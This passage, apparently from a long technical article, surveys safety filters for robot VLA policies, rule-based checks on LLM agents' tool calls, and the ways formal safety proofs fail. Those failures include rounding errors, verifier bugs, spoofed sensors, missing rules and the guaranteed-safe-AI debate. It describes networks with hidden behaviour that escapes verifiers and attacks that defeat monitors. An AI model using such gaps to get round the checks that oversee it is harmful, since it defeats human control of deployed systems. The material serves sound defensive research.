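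5. At every control step, a quadratic program finds the action nearest to the VLA's proposal that satisfies the barrier condition.

The barrier relies on the fact that two ellipsoids can't overlap if a plane fits between them. AEGIS chooses a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid, and h is the signed distance from this plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. If both shapes are balls, with radii of 10 cm and 5 cm and centres 25 cm apart, h is 10 cm when the plane faces the obstacle squarely. Turning the plane by 60° reduces h to 25 × cos 60° − 15 = −2.5 cm, so the plane no longer shows that the balls are apart. AEGIS therefore treats the plane's direction as an extra state variable and turns the plane as the gripper moves, which keeps the check from being too conservative.

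AEGIS sets the constant α in the barrier condition to 10. In the example, the gripper may then approach the obstacle at up to 1 m/s when the gap is 10 cm, and at up to 0.1 m/s when it is 1 cm. If the gripper moves straight toward the obstacle at the highest permitted speed and holds that speed for a 0.05 s control step, it halves the gap.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the two start apart and each lies entirely inside its ellipsoid. The first four steps have to make the second condition true, and no proof covers them. If step 3 discards the points on the neck of a bottle, for example, the ellipsoid will contain all the remaining points but not the whole bottle.

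SafeLIBERO has 32 simulated scenes with 50 runs each. In every scene, an everyday object stands close to the robot's target or in the robot's path. π0.5 alone collided in 82.9% of runs and completed the task in 57.8%. With AEGIS, it collided in 31.1% and completed the task in 67.5%. The filter improved task completion because a robot that knocks over an obstacle often blocks its own way. But on the longest tasks, the success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with AEGIS.

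Many of the remaining collisions happened because the vision models chose the wrong object, got its position wrong or underestimated its size. Others involved a part of the arm that AEGIS doesn't check.

### Protecting the rest of the arm

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) cover the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and give each its own barrier condition. With the same cameras and controller, this reduced collisions on SafeLIBERO from 31.3% with only the gripper protected to 25.2%.

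Better vision would not remove all the remaining collisions. When the filter received the hazard's exact shape and position from the simulator, the collision rate was still 14.4%. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids, and the filter only approximates how the protected parts will move. If no action satisfies all five conditions, the filter carries out the VLA's original action, so the check isn't sound in that case. The benchmark also counts a run as a collision whenever the hazard shifts by more than a millimetre, even if the robot never touched it.

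*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Its filter divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones, and solves Poisson's equation to get a function h that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the free space. A single function can therefore describe any number of obstacles of any shape. The same equation gives the steady temperature of an evenly heated room whose obstacles are kept at 0°. Between two walls 1 m apart, one solution is h = x(1 − x), where x is the distance from the first wall.

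The filter checks a finite sample of points on the arm's surface, 679 in one timing test, and enlarges every obstacle by the spacing between samples to account for the points it doesn't check. When the gripper picks something up, the filter adds sample points around the object. It uses 1 cm cells near the task and 3 cm cells elsewhere, so one update takes 8.5 ms instead of the 262 ms needed with 1 cm cells everywhere.

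This reduced the collision rate on SafeLIBERO from 76.9% to 8.8%, compared with 27.0% for AEGIS. Without the extra points for held objects, the rate was 23.3%. The stricter filter also prevented some tasks from being finished, and its success rate was 55.5%, compared with 68.1% for AEGIS. Both methods finished about the same share of runs without a collision.

The guarantee holds only if the map of occupied cells includes every obstacle, the held object doesn't slip, and the arm follows its commanded velocities closely enough. Avoiding a fast obstacle can also require the joints to move faster than they can. On a real arm, the filter kept h positive while the robot twice put a banana in a bowl and a person repeatedly got in its way.

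### When the hazard moves

AEGIS locates the obstacle once, at the start of a run, because querying a vision-language model at every step would take too long. If the obstacle then moves, the filter protects the wrong place.

Agarwal and Raghunathan track the hazard with *optical flow*, which measures how small patches of the image shift between frames. Every five control steps, the filter moves the ellipsoid to follow the hazard without changing the ellipsoid's shape or orientation. In tests where the hazard moved 30 cm in one direction, the VLA alone collided in 46.0% of runs. The collision rate was 30.3% with a stationary ellipsoid, 22.4% with tracking, and 18.4% with the hazard's exact shape and motion.

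The barrier condition doesn't include the hazard's velocity, so each check applies only to the hazard's last estimated position. At the test speed of 5 cm/s, it moves 1.25 cm between updates. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore treat the lower collision rate as an empirical result, not a guarantee. In 6 of 624 runs, the vision-language model misnamed the hazard and the filter guarded a different object.

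*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes KNOWS, a filter that does not use the separate vision-language model. Inside π0.5, components called *attention heads* determine how much weight each part of the image gets, and one of them reliably indicates the object that the robot is about to handle. KNOWS reads this head at every step and treats all the other objects as obstacles. With moving obstacles, the robot collided in an average of 26.9% of runs using KNOWS, compared with 70.8% using a filter whose obstacle ellipsoid stayed in place. KNOWS did worse with still obstacles, at 27.4% compared with 20.8%, although the other filter had exact information from the simulator. KNOWS checks only the gripper, and the paper calls its barrier a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

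### Finishing the task after a correction

A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns from demonstrations, and a correction can push the robot into a position that appears in none of them. The robot is still safe there, but the model may no longer produce actions that complete the task.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) correct the model's actions while it is still producing them. The model, π0.5, starts with a chunk of random numbers and refines it in ten rounds. After each round, the method adds up the planned movements to predict where the gripper will be after each of the ten actions. If any position breaks the barrier condition, an optimiser finds the smallest change to the whole chunk that satisfies the condition. The next round starts from the corrected chunk, so the model can adapt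 the rest of its plan. Early actions can also change to avoid a collision later in the chunk.

On the longest SafeLIBERO tasks, the new method's success rate was 76.8%, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS. The new method had an advantage because it got the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them in images.

The method's distance formula is also slightly unsound. It measures the gap along the line between the centres of the gripper and the obstacle, which may not be the shortest gap. The tests model the gripper as an ellipsoid with half-widths of 6 cm and 12 cm along two of its axes. If the obstacle's centre is 12 cm from the gripper's centre along each of these axes, the formula overstates the gap by almost 9 mm, which is most of the 1 cm safety margin.

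Another option is to keep the filter separate but give it a route. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), uses the chunk to predict whether an obstacle blocks the path. If so, the method picks waypoints that lead around the obstacle, to the left or right, and back to the original path. The quadratic program favors actions that lead to the next waypoint while still enforcing the barrier condition. The gains over AEGIS were small, and the test had only ten runs per task.

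The table compares these filters on SafeLIBERO with stationary obstacles. Each row comes from a different set of tests, so numbers are comparable only within a row. With AEGIS, collisions occurred in 22% to 35% of runs, depending on who tested it and how.

| New filter | Collisions: no filter | Collisions: AEGIS | Collisions: new filter | Success: no filter | Success: AEGIS | Success: new filter |
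|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole arm and held object (VLPSA) | 76.9% | 27.0% | 8.8% | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
| Five ellipsoids with tracking | 83.4% | 30.8% | 27.0% | 60.0% | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| Correction during generation | 81.3% | 22.2% | 17.2% | 50.9% | 68.1% | 81.6% |
| Route guidance | – | 35.3% | 30.9% | – | 62.8% | 65.0% |

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) changes the demonstrations instead of the filter. The researchers recorded people guiding a real robot arm to its goal along different paths, some curved and others shifted to the left or right. In a second version, obstacles blocked the direct path and people steered the arm around them in several ways. The models learned from these recordings, and an AEGIS-style filter checked their actions during the tests.

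In one task, π0.5 had to put a sponge in a basket with an obstacle in the way. Without a filter, it collided in all 20 runs. With the filter and training on ordinary demonstrations, it never collided but finished the task only once. It finished 13 times after training on varied paths, and 15 times after training on paths around obstacles. The filter prevented collisions in all 240 runs of the main experiment, which covered two tasks and two VLAs. Training on varied paths could not replace the filter, since without it the model still collided in 20% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% of runs with unfamiliar ones.

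### Rules that are hard to write as geometry

A robot that lifts an open bag should not spill what is inside, but nobody can easily write down which grips and movements cause a spill. *Latent safety filters* learn this from images. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, build one in four steps:

1. Train a *world model* on recorded images and actions. It compresses what the cameras show into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change it.
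2. Have people mark the images in which something has spilled, and train a network to give each latent state a margin, positive if it is safe and negative if it isn't.
3. Use reinforcement learning inside the world model to train a Hamilton-Jacobi value function, which estimates the lowest future margin for each action.
4. During operation, choose the action closest to the proposed one whose estimate is high enough compared with that of the safest action.

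Earlier latent filters switched to a separate safety policy when a spill was close, which often stopped the robot from finishing its task. They couldn't easily make smaller corrections, because a network trained only to separate safe images from spills gives nearly the same margin to every safe state. Suppose one action would leave the bag almost tipping over and another would keep it steady. If both get a margin of 1, the filter can't use the margins to choose between them. If they get 0.1 and 0.8, and the filter requires at least half the best value, it rejects the first action well before anything spills.

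Nakamura and colleagues therefore penalise sudden changes in the margin during training, which needs no extra labels. They prove that, under certain conditions, a smoother margin guarantees a smoother value function. They also include the task policy's actions in the training data, because estimates based only on very cautious behaviour are unreliable for the actions the filter must check. On a real robot arm, 80% of runs finished without a failure, compared with 38% with a switching filter.

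The smoothness theorem does not establish whether the learned permissible set is correct. The filter may accept an action that causes a spill if the world model predicts wrongly, the value estimate is too high, or the cameras don't capture the problem. Sampling could bound how often this happens, but only in situations like the sampled ones.

### Software agents and tool calls

Large language models also act through software by making *tool calls*, which are structured requests such as "refund $180 for order 5521". The model can write any amount, so the range of choices is again too large to list. A check can compare the amount with a permissible set before the request is carried out. AWS Greenlight, an Amazon product in preview as of December 2026, checks agents' tool calls against written rules.

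To see how a solver can do this, suppose a shop has three rules. Refunds for an order may not add up to more than its price, a refund above $200 needs a manager's approval, and customers must ask within 30 days. Someone first has to translate these into formulas:

r > 0
r + p ≤ c
r ≤ 200 or m
t ≤ 30

Here r is the refund, p is the sum of earlier refunds, c is the price, t is the number of days since delivery, and m is true if a manager has approved. The checker takes r from the tool call and the other values from the shop's records. If the order cost $250 and the customer has already received $100, a refund of $180 breaks the shop's first rule because total refunds would be $280.

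When every value is known, checking a call takes only simple arithmetic. A solver becomes useful when a value is missing. If the approval record is unavailable, the solver looks for a value of m that would break a rule. For a refund of $140 it finds none, so the call is permissible whether m is true or false. For a refund of $220 on a more expensive order, the call breaks the rules if m is false, so a sound checker has to reject it while m is unknown.

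The solver can also test the rules before any agent uses them. If the designer had written r ≤ c instead of r + p ≤ c, the solver could look for a permitted call that brings total refunds above the price. It might return c = 250, p = 100 and r = 250, which would pay back $350 on a $250 order. The solver can also find conflicts between rules. If a new rule requires a full refund in the first 14 days, every possible refund amount for an unapproved $250 order in that period breaks at least one rule.

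These formulas contain only sums, comparisons and yes-or-no values, so a solver can always decide them. If the amounts are in whole cents, there are also no rounding errors. The check can then be sound and complete with respect to the formulas, which is rare for checks on robots.

Projection is less suitable for correcting a software agent's rejected call. It would change the $180 refund to $150, the largest amount the rules allow. For a robot, a nearby action usually has a similar effect, but a payment close to the right amount may still be wrong. It makes more sense to block the call and tell the agent which rule it broke. Unlike a moving car, a software agent can usually pause while it looks for another option.

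The largest difference from physical control is the dynamics. To decide whether a car may accelerate, the check has to predict its motion, allowing for weak brakes and sensor errors. A refund changes the account in a known way, from p to p + r, and the account doesn't keep changing afterwards.

The rules still have to account for what earlier calls have done. A limit of $500 per payment allows an agent to make ten payments of $500. A limit on the daily total prevents this, but the checker has to keep the total up to date. If $900 of a $1,000 limit has been spent and two $80 payments arrive at the same time, each passes when checked against $900, but together they bring the total to $1,060. The checker has to reserve the first amount before it checks the second.

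Some tool calls need a model of the outside world. An order to buy 100 shares at the market price has no fixed cost, so a spending limit can't be checked from the call alone. The designer can require every order to state a maximum price, which makes the check simple arithmetic again. Otherwise the designer has to assume a bound on how far the price could rise before the order goes through, just as a robot's designer assumes a bound on the wind.

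## What can a proof of permissibility fail to cover?

A proof that an agent's actions are permissible is about a mathematical description of the agent. The description fixes how the computer calculates, how long a check takes, what the sensors report and which outcomes count as harm. The running system can differ from it in any of these. (Earlier sections dealt with what happens between control steps and with ordinary errors in the model or the sensors.)

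### Rounding

Rounding the car's limit of 1.6077… m/s² to 1.61 was enough to make its check unsound, and computers round after almost every operation. They usually store *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, a common format, keeps 24 binary digits, so it stores 2²⁴ + 1 as 2²⁴, and subtracting 2²⁴ then leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs handled at once.

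Rounding can also break properties that are obvious in exact arithmetic. The function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use as an activation function, never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* shows that its computed value in single precision sometimes does. When x goes from 15 to about 15.000003, the computed value drops from 0.9375 to 0.93749994.

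Most network verifiers prove statements about an ideal network that calculates with real numbers. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between this ideal network and the one that actually runs. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this gap can invalidate a proof. They found small changes to certain images that altered a network's answer, even though a complete verifier had certified that no such changes existed.

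In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave normally on some computers and misclassify almost everything on others. One network classified 98% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.1% at another. They tested ten verifier set-ups on four kinds of hidden behaviour, and every set-up missed at least two kinds.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined how much rounding matters to a certifier that computes without it. The certifier guarantees that an image's classification won't change if the image changes by less than a given amount. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search of the certified test images found none for changes of practical size, from 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then altered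 the weights to magnify the rounding errors. One classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false. For the other two, at least 2.5% and 7.9% were false. Rounding is therefore a small risk for a network trained in-house, but a larger one if the network comes from an untrusted supplier.

For the car, one rounding in single precision shifts a distance near 9.3 m by at most half a micrometre, well within the 1.4 mm margin left by the limit of 1.60 m/s². A filter that projects actions exactly onto the boundary leaves no margin, so even a tiny error can put an action outside the permissible region.

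The remedy is to round in the safe direction. Suppose a simple controller keeps only two decimals and checks the car's rule, 9.0 + 0.185a + 0.001a² ≤ 9.3, for a = 1.61. Rounding to the nearest hundredth turns the two terms that contain a from 0.29785 and 0.00259 into 0.30 and 0.00, so the total is 9.30 and the check wrongly accepts the action. Interval arithmetic instead rounds each term both down and up, which puts the total between 9.29 and 9.31. The result is "unknown", which a sound check treats as a rejection. For a = 1.5 the total lies between 9.27 and 9.29, so the check accepts the action. It also rejects a = 1.60 as "unknown", although that action is permissible, so coarse arithmetic makes the check more conservative.

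A network needs more care because the order of its additions can vary. Szász and colleagues prove that intervals computed in one order can fail to contain a result computed in another. They expect that sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed and known order of operations. Murray keeps the proof about the ideal network and separately bounds how far rounding could move its outputs, for every input within the certified distance. An input is then certified only if it has that much extra margin. Certification still takes only milliseconds per input, and the extra margin ruled out few certificates on most of the networks he tested.

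Another option is to run the network with coarser numbers whose rounding is easier to analyse. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that verifying such networks against a linear rule is in NP, as it is for real-number networks. But existing tools for checking software are far from ready for this task. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight of them on 912 pieces of network code, and on average they gave the right verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%.

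### Bugs in the verifier

A bug in a verifier can produce a false proof, so the organisers of VNN-COMP want tools to produce *proof certificates* that a separate program can check. For the two conflicting barrier conditions from an earlier section, the certificate is the pair of weights, 1 and 1.8, that exposed the conflict. A checker only has to redo the addition, regardless of how the verifier found the weights. For a ReLU network, the certificate can list the cases of active and inactive neurons, with a set of weights for each case that rules out a violation.

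*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) gives two conditions for making it worthwhile to check a verifier's proofs with a separate checker. The checker has to be much simpler than the verifier, and it has to give strong guarantees of its own. The paper describes the first certified checker for neural network proofs.

Checking proofs has already exposed errors. *PICID* (2025) presents a verifier that records its proofs. An independent checker rejected the proofs behind two of its "no violation" answers. In a third case, PICID reported no violation but another verifier found one, and PICID's proof had a gap.

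The certificates can be large because a verifier derives many facts that the final certificate doesn't need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing these facts. The best method made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification itself took 7% to 20% longer.

### From a proved model to a running filter

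A run-time filter can have bugs too. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the filter's checks from the safety proof instead of having a programmer write them. The designer first proves in differential dynamic logic that a model is safe. For a water tank, the model might let the controller choose any inflow up to (m − x)/ε, where x is the water level, m the maximum and ε the longest time between two decisions. ModelPlex then turns the model into a formula that compares the values before and after each decision, and produces a proof that the formula is correct.

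It also produces a second monitor, which checks whether sensor readings fit the model of the physical world. If they don't, the safety proof no longer applies and a fallback takes over. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that even the fallback is guaranteed to work only if reality can depart from the model by no more than a limited amount.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, extended the chain of proofs down to machine code:

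1. The prover KeYmaera X checks that the model is safe.
2. VeriPhy generates a *sandbox*, a program that tests each command from an untrusted controller and replaces it with a fallback if it fails.
3. A proof in a second prover shows that the sandbox stays sound when it uses intervals of 32-bit whole numbers instead of real numbers.
4. A verified compiler translates the sandbox into machine code.

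A test of the sandbox used a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s and a control cycle of at most 0.22 s. The robot may keep driving only if the obstacle is at least 0.22 × 25 = 5.5 cm away. When a deliberately faulty controller sped up near the obstacle, the sandbox stopped the robot in time.

The proof by Bohrer and colleagues doesn't cover the core code of two provers (about 12,000 lines), a parser, or a solver for real arithmetic, all of which they have to trust. They also assume, without proving it, that the untrusted controller can't overwrite the sandbox's memory and that the sensor and motor drivers work as specified.

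The proof also assumes that each check finishes on time. Suppose the car at 9.3 m accelerates at 1.6 m/s², which is permissible for a 0.1 s step, but the next check finishes 0.1 s late. The car now needs 10.52 m in total to stop, so it hits the wall at 3.5 m/s even with full braking. VeriPhy clears unused memory after every cycle to make the timing predictable. This lowers the risk of a late check but doesn't rule it out, so the second monitor also raises an alarm when a cycle takes too long.

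A proof can also allow for facts that the agent learns later. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) considers a train whose actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. The proof holds for every value of θ and φ within certain bounds, and measurements tighten the bounds while the train runs. If a command of 1 m/s² produces 1.1 and a command of −1 produces −0.7, then, ignoring measurement noise, θ is 0.9 and φ is 0.2.

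The filter relies only on the braking that the bounds guarantee. With a maximum braking command of 5 m/s², the bounds θ ≥ 0.8 and φ ≤ 0.5 guarantee braking of 3.5 m/s², so the train needs at most 11.6 m to stop from 9 m/s. If measurements tighten the bounds to θ ≥ 0.88 and φ ≤ 0.25, the guaranteed braking rises to 4.15 m/s² and the distance falls to 9.8 m. The method requires that tightening the bounds never shrinks the safe set, so learning cannot make a safe state unsafe. Because the measurements are noisy, the overall guarantee is probabilistic.

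### Interference with sensors and commands

VeriPhy's theorem assumes that the sensor readings are accurate, and its second monitor can't fully test that assumption. For the wheeled robot, the monitor mainly checks that the new distance reading leaves enough room for the rest of the cycle. If an attacker froze the reading at 75 cm, the reading would pass this check every time, and the robot would drive into the obstacle.

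A stricter monitor could compare the change in the readings with how far the robot has travelled. The robot's distance sensor can be off by 3 cm, so the change between two readings from a working sensor can be off by 6 cm. At full speed the robot covers 5 cm in each 0.2 s cycle, so a monitor that compares only successive readings would never detect the frozen sensor. A monitor that compares readings two cycles apart would raise an alarm, because the readings should have changed by 10 cm. An attacker who knows the tolerance could still overstate the distance by 6 cm, twice the robot's safety margin.

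Redundant sensors give a stronger defence. If a car has three distance sensors and an attacker controls one, the middle reading is never outside the range of the two honest ones. For example, if the honest readings are 9.25 m and 9.35 m and the false one is 20 m, the middle reading is 9.35 m. In general, 2k + 1 sensors tolerate k false ones. The defence assumes that the attacker can't control more than k sensors, which may be wrong if they all run the same software.

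Commands need protection after the check as well as before it, because an attacker could change an approved command on its way to the motors. The filter can attach a cryptographic code that the motors verify, which works as long as the key stays secret. Each command also needs a time stamp, so that an attacker can't record a permissible command and resend it in a state where it is no longer permissible. An attacker who blocks all commands is harder to deal with, because the motors then need a default action that is safe without further instructions. A car on an empty road can brake, but an aircraft can't stop in flight.

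### Harm that the rules leave out

The rule for VeriPhy's robot is that the distance to the obstacle never falls below zero. The robot can satisfy it and still run over a cable or block a fire exit, because neither appears in the model. Adding rules also changes which actions are permissible. Suppose the car is a bus with standing passengers, who might fall if it braked at 5 m/s². Limiting braking to 1.5 m/s² protects them but increases the bus's stopping distance at 9 m/s to 27 m, so it has to start braking much earlier.

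A proof can't reveal that a rule is missing, so designers look for missing rules in other ways. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a drone for inspecting mines whose developers began by listing hazards. Besides collisions, the list included fires and explosions, which a rule about keeping away from walls wouldn't address. Another project formalised 20 requirements for a robot arm that captures space debris. Some seemed satisfied in simulation, but tests on a physical arm exposed limitations of the hardware.

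Harm can also build up over a series of permissible actions. Each stop heats the car's brakes, and after many stops they might deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5. The check would then underestimate the stopping distance from 9 m/s by 2 m. Either of the earlier remedies, tracking the temperature or assuming the weaker brakes throughout, would prevent this.

Risk can also accumulate across actions that are each within the limit. Suppose a robot may have at most a 10% chance of disaster over a whole task, and each of two shortcuts carries a 6% chance. Either shortcut alone is within the limit, but taking both brings the risk to 11.6%. Heck and colleagues show that a common type of filter, the *δ-shield*, fails for this reason. It blocks an action only if the action raises the probability of disaster too much at that step, so a policy can pass every check and still exceed the limit for the whole task.

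A filter that enforces the total has to track the agent's past actions. Heck and colleagues' *pessimistic* shield is based on the worst case for what the policy would have done in situations that didn't arise. It keeps the total within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed no more actions than a shield that permits no avoidable risk. An *optimistic* shield is based on the best case and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weaker. Heck and colleagues also build shields from records of earlier runs. These keep the strong guarantee and allow considerably more actions, though they may need very many records. These results all apply to systems with finitely many states and actions.

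### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such guarantees to AI systems far more capable than a braking controller. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people can be sure of controlling very powerful AI only if it provably meets requirements humans have set. Their case relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A powerful AI could search for the proof and a small, simple program could check it, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

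*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, divides the task into three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* says which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the model. For the car, simple versions of these are its equations of motion, the rule that it must be able to stop, and the proof that its check enforces the rule. The guarantee may also be a bound on the probability of harm. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach, with AI helping to write the models and proofs.

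Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Proving that an AI won't cause a pandemic, for example, would require a far more detailed model of human biology and behaviour than anyone has, and measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can make. A proof also can't show that a machine still matches its description. Parts wear out and people tamper with them, so someone has to keep inspecting the machine.

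Researchers who build verified systems accept part of this. Mitsch and Platzer write that any model of a physical system necessarily deviates from the real world, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists modelling unpredictable environments among the field's main challenges.

A proof depends on a model of the world, but the model can be simple if it errs on the safe side. For example, a check that assumes a car can brake at only 1 m/s² holds on both ice and dry roads without modelling either surface. Monitors can also detect some departures from the model. Testing depends on assumptions about the world too, although testers often leave them unstated.

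This reply is convincing for braking because physics usefully limits what can happen. It is much weaker for the effects of a new molecule on the body or of a message on its readers, because nobody knows a bound on these effects that is both reliable and narrow. A conservative model would have to treat almost any outcome as possible, so a sound check based on it would reject nearly every action. The case for guaranteed safe AI is therefore strongest in narrow tasks, where an AI's effects pass through a few channels that people can measure and limit.

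AI has made the proofs easier to write. Murray developed his theory of rounding errors with Claude Code and ChatGPT, which also helped write the formal proofs for the proof checker Rocq. He audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems, while Rocq checked the proof steps. A separate Python program, also written with AI, issues the certificates, and no formal proof covers it.

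Murray's subject suits this unusually well because a published standard specifies how floating-point numbers behave, while none specifies how a road or a crowd behaves. AI can still help with modelling by suggesting variables that a designer overlooked, translating rules into formulas or searching for cases the rules miss. But a proof checker will accept a correct proof about a wrong model, so someone has to compare the model with the world. Even if an AI could write the proof quickly, the car brake on the test bench would still need its 119 test stops first.
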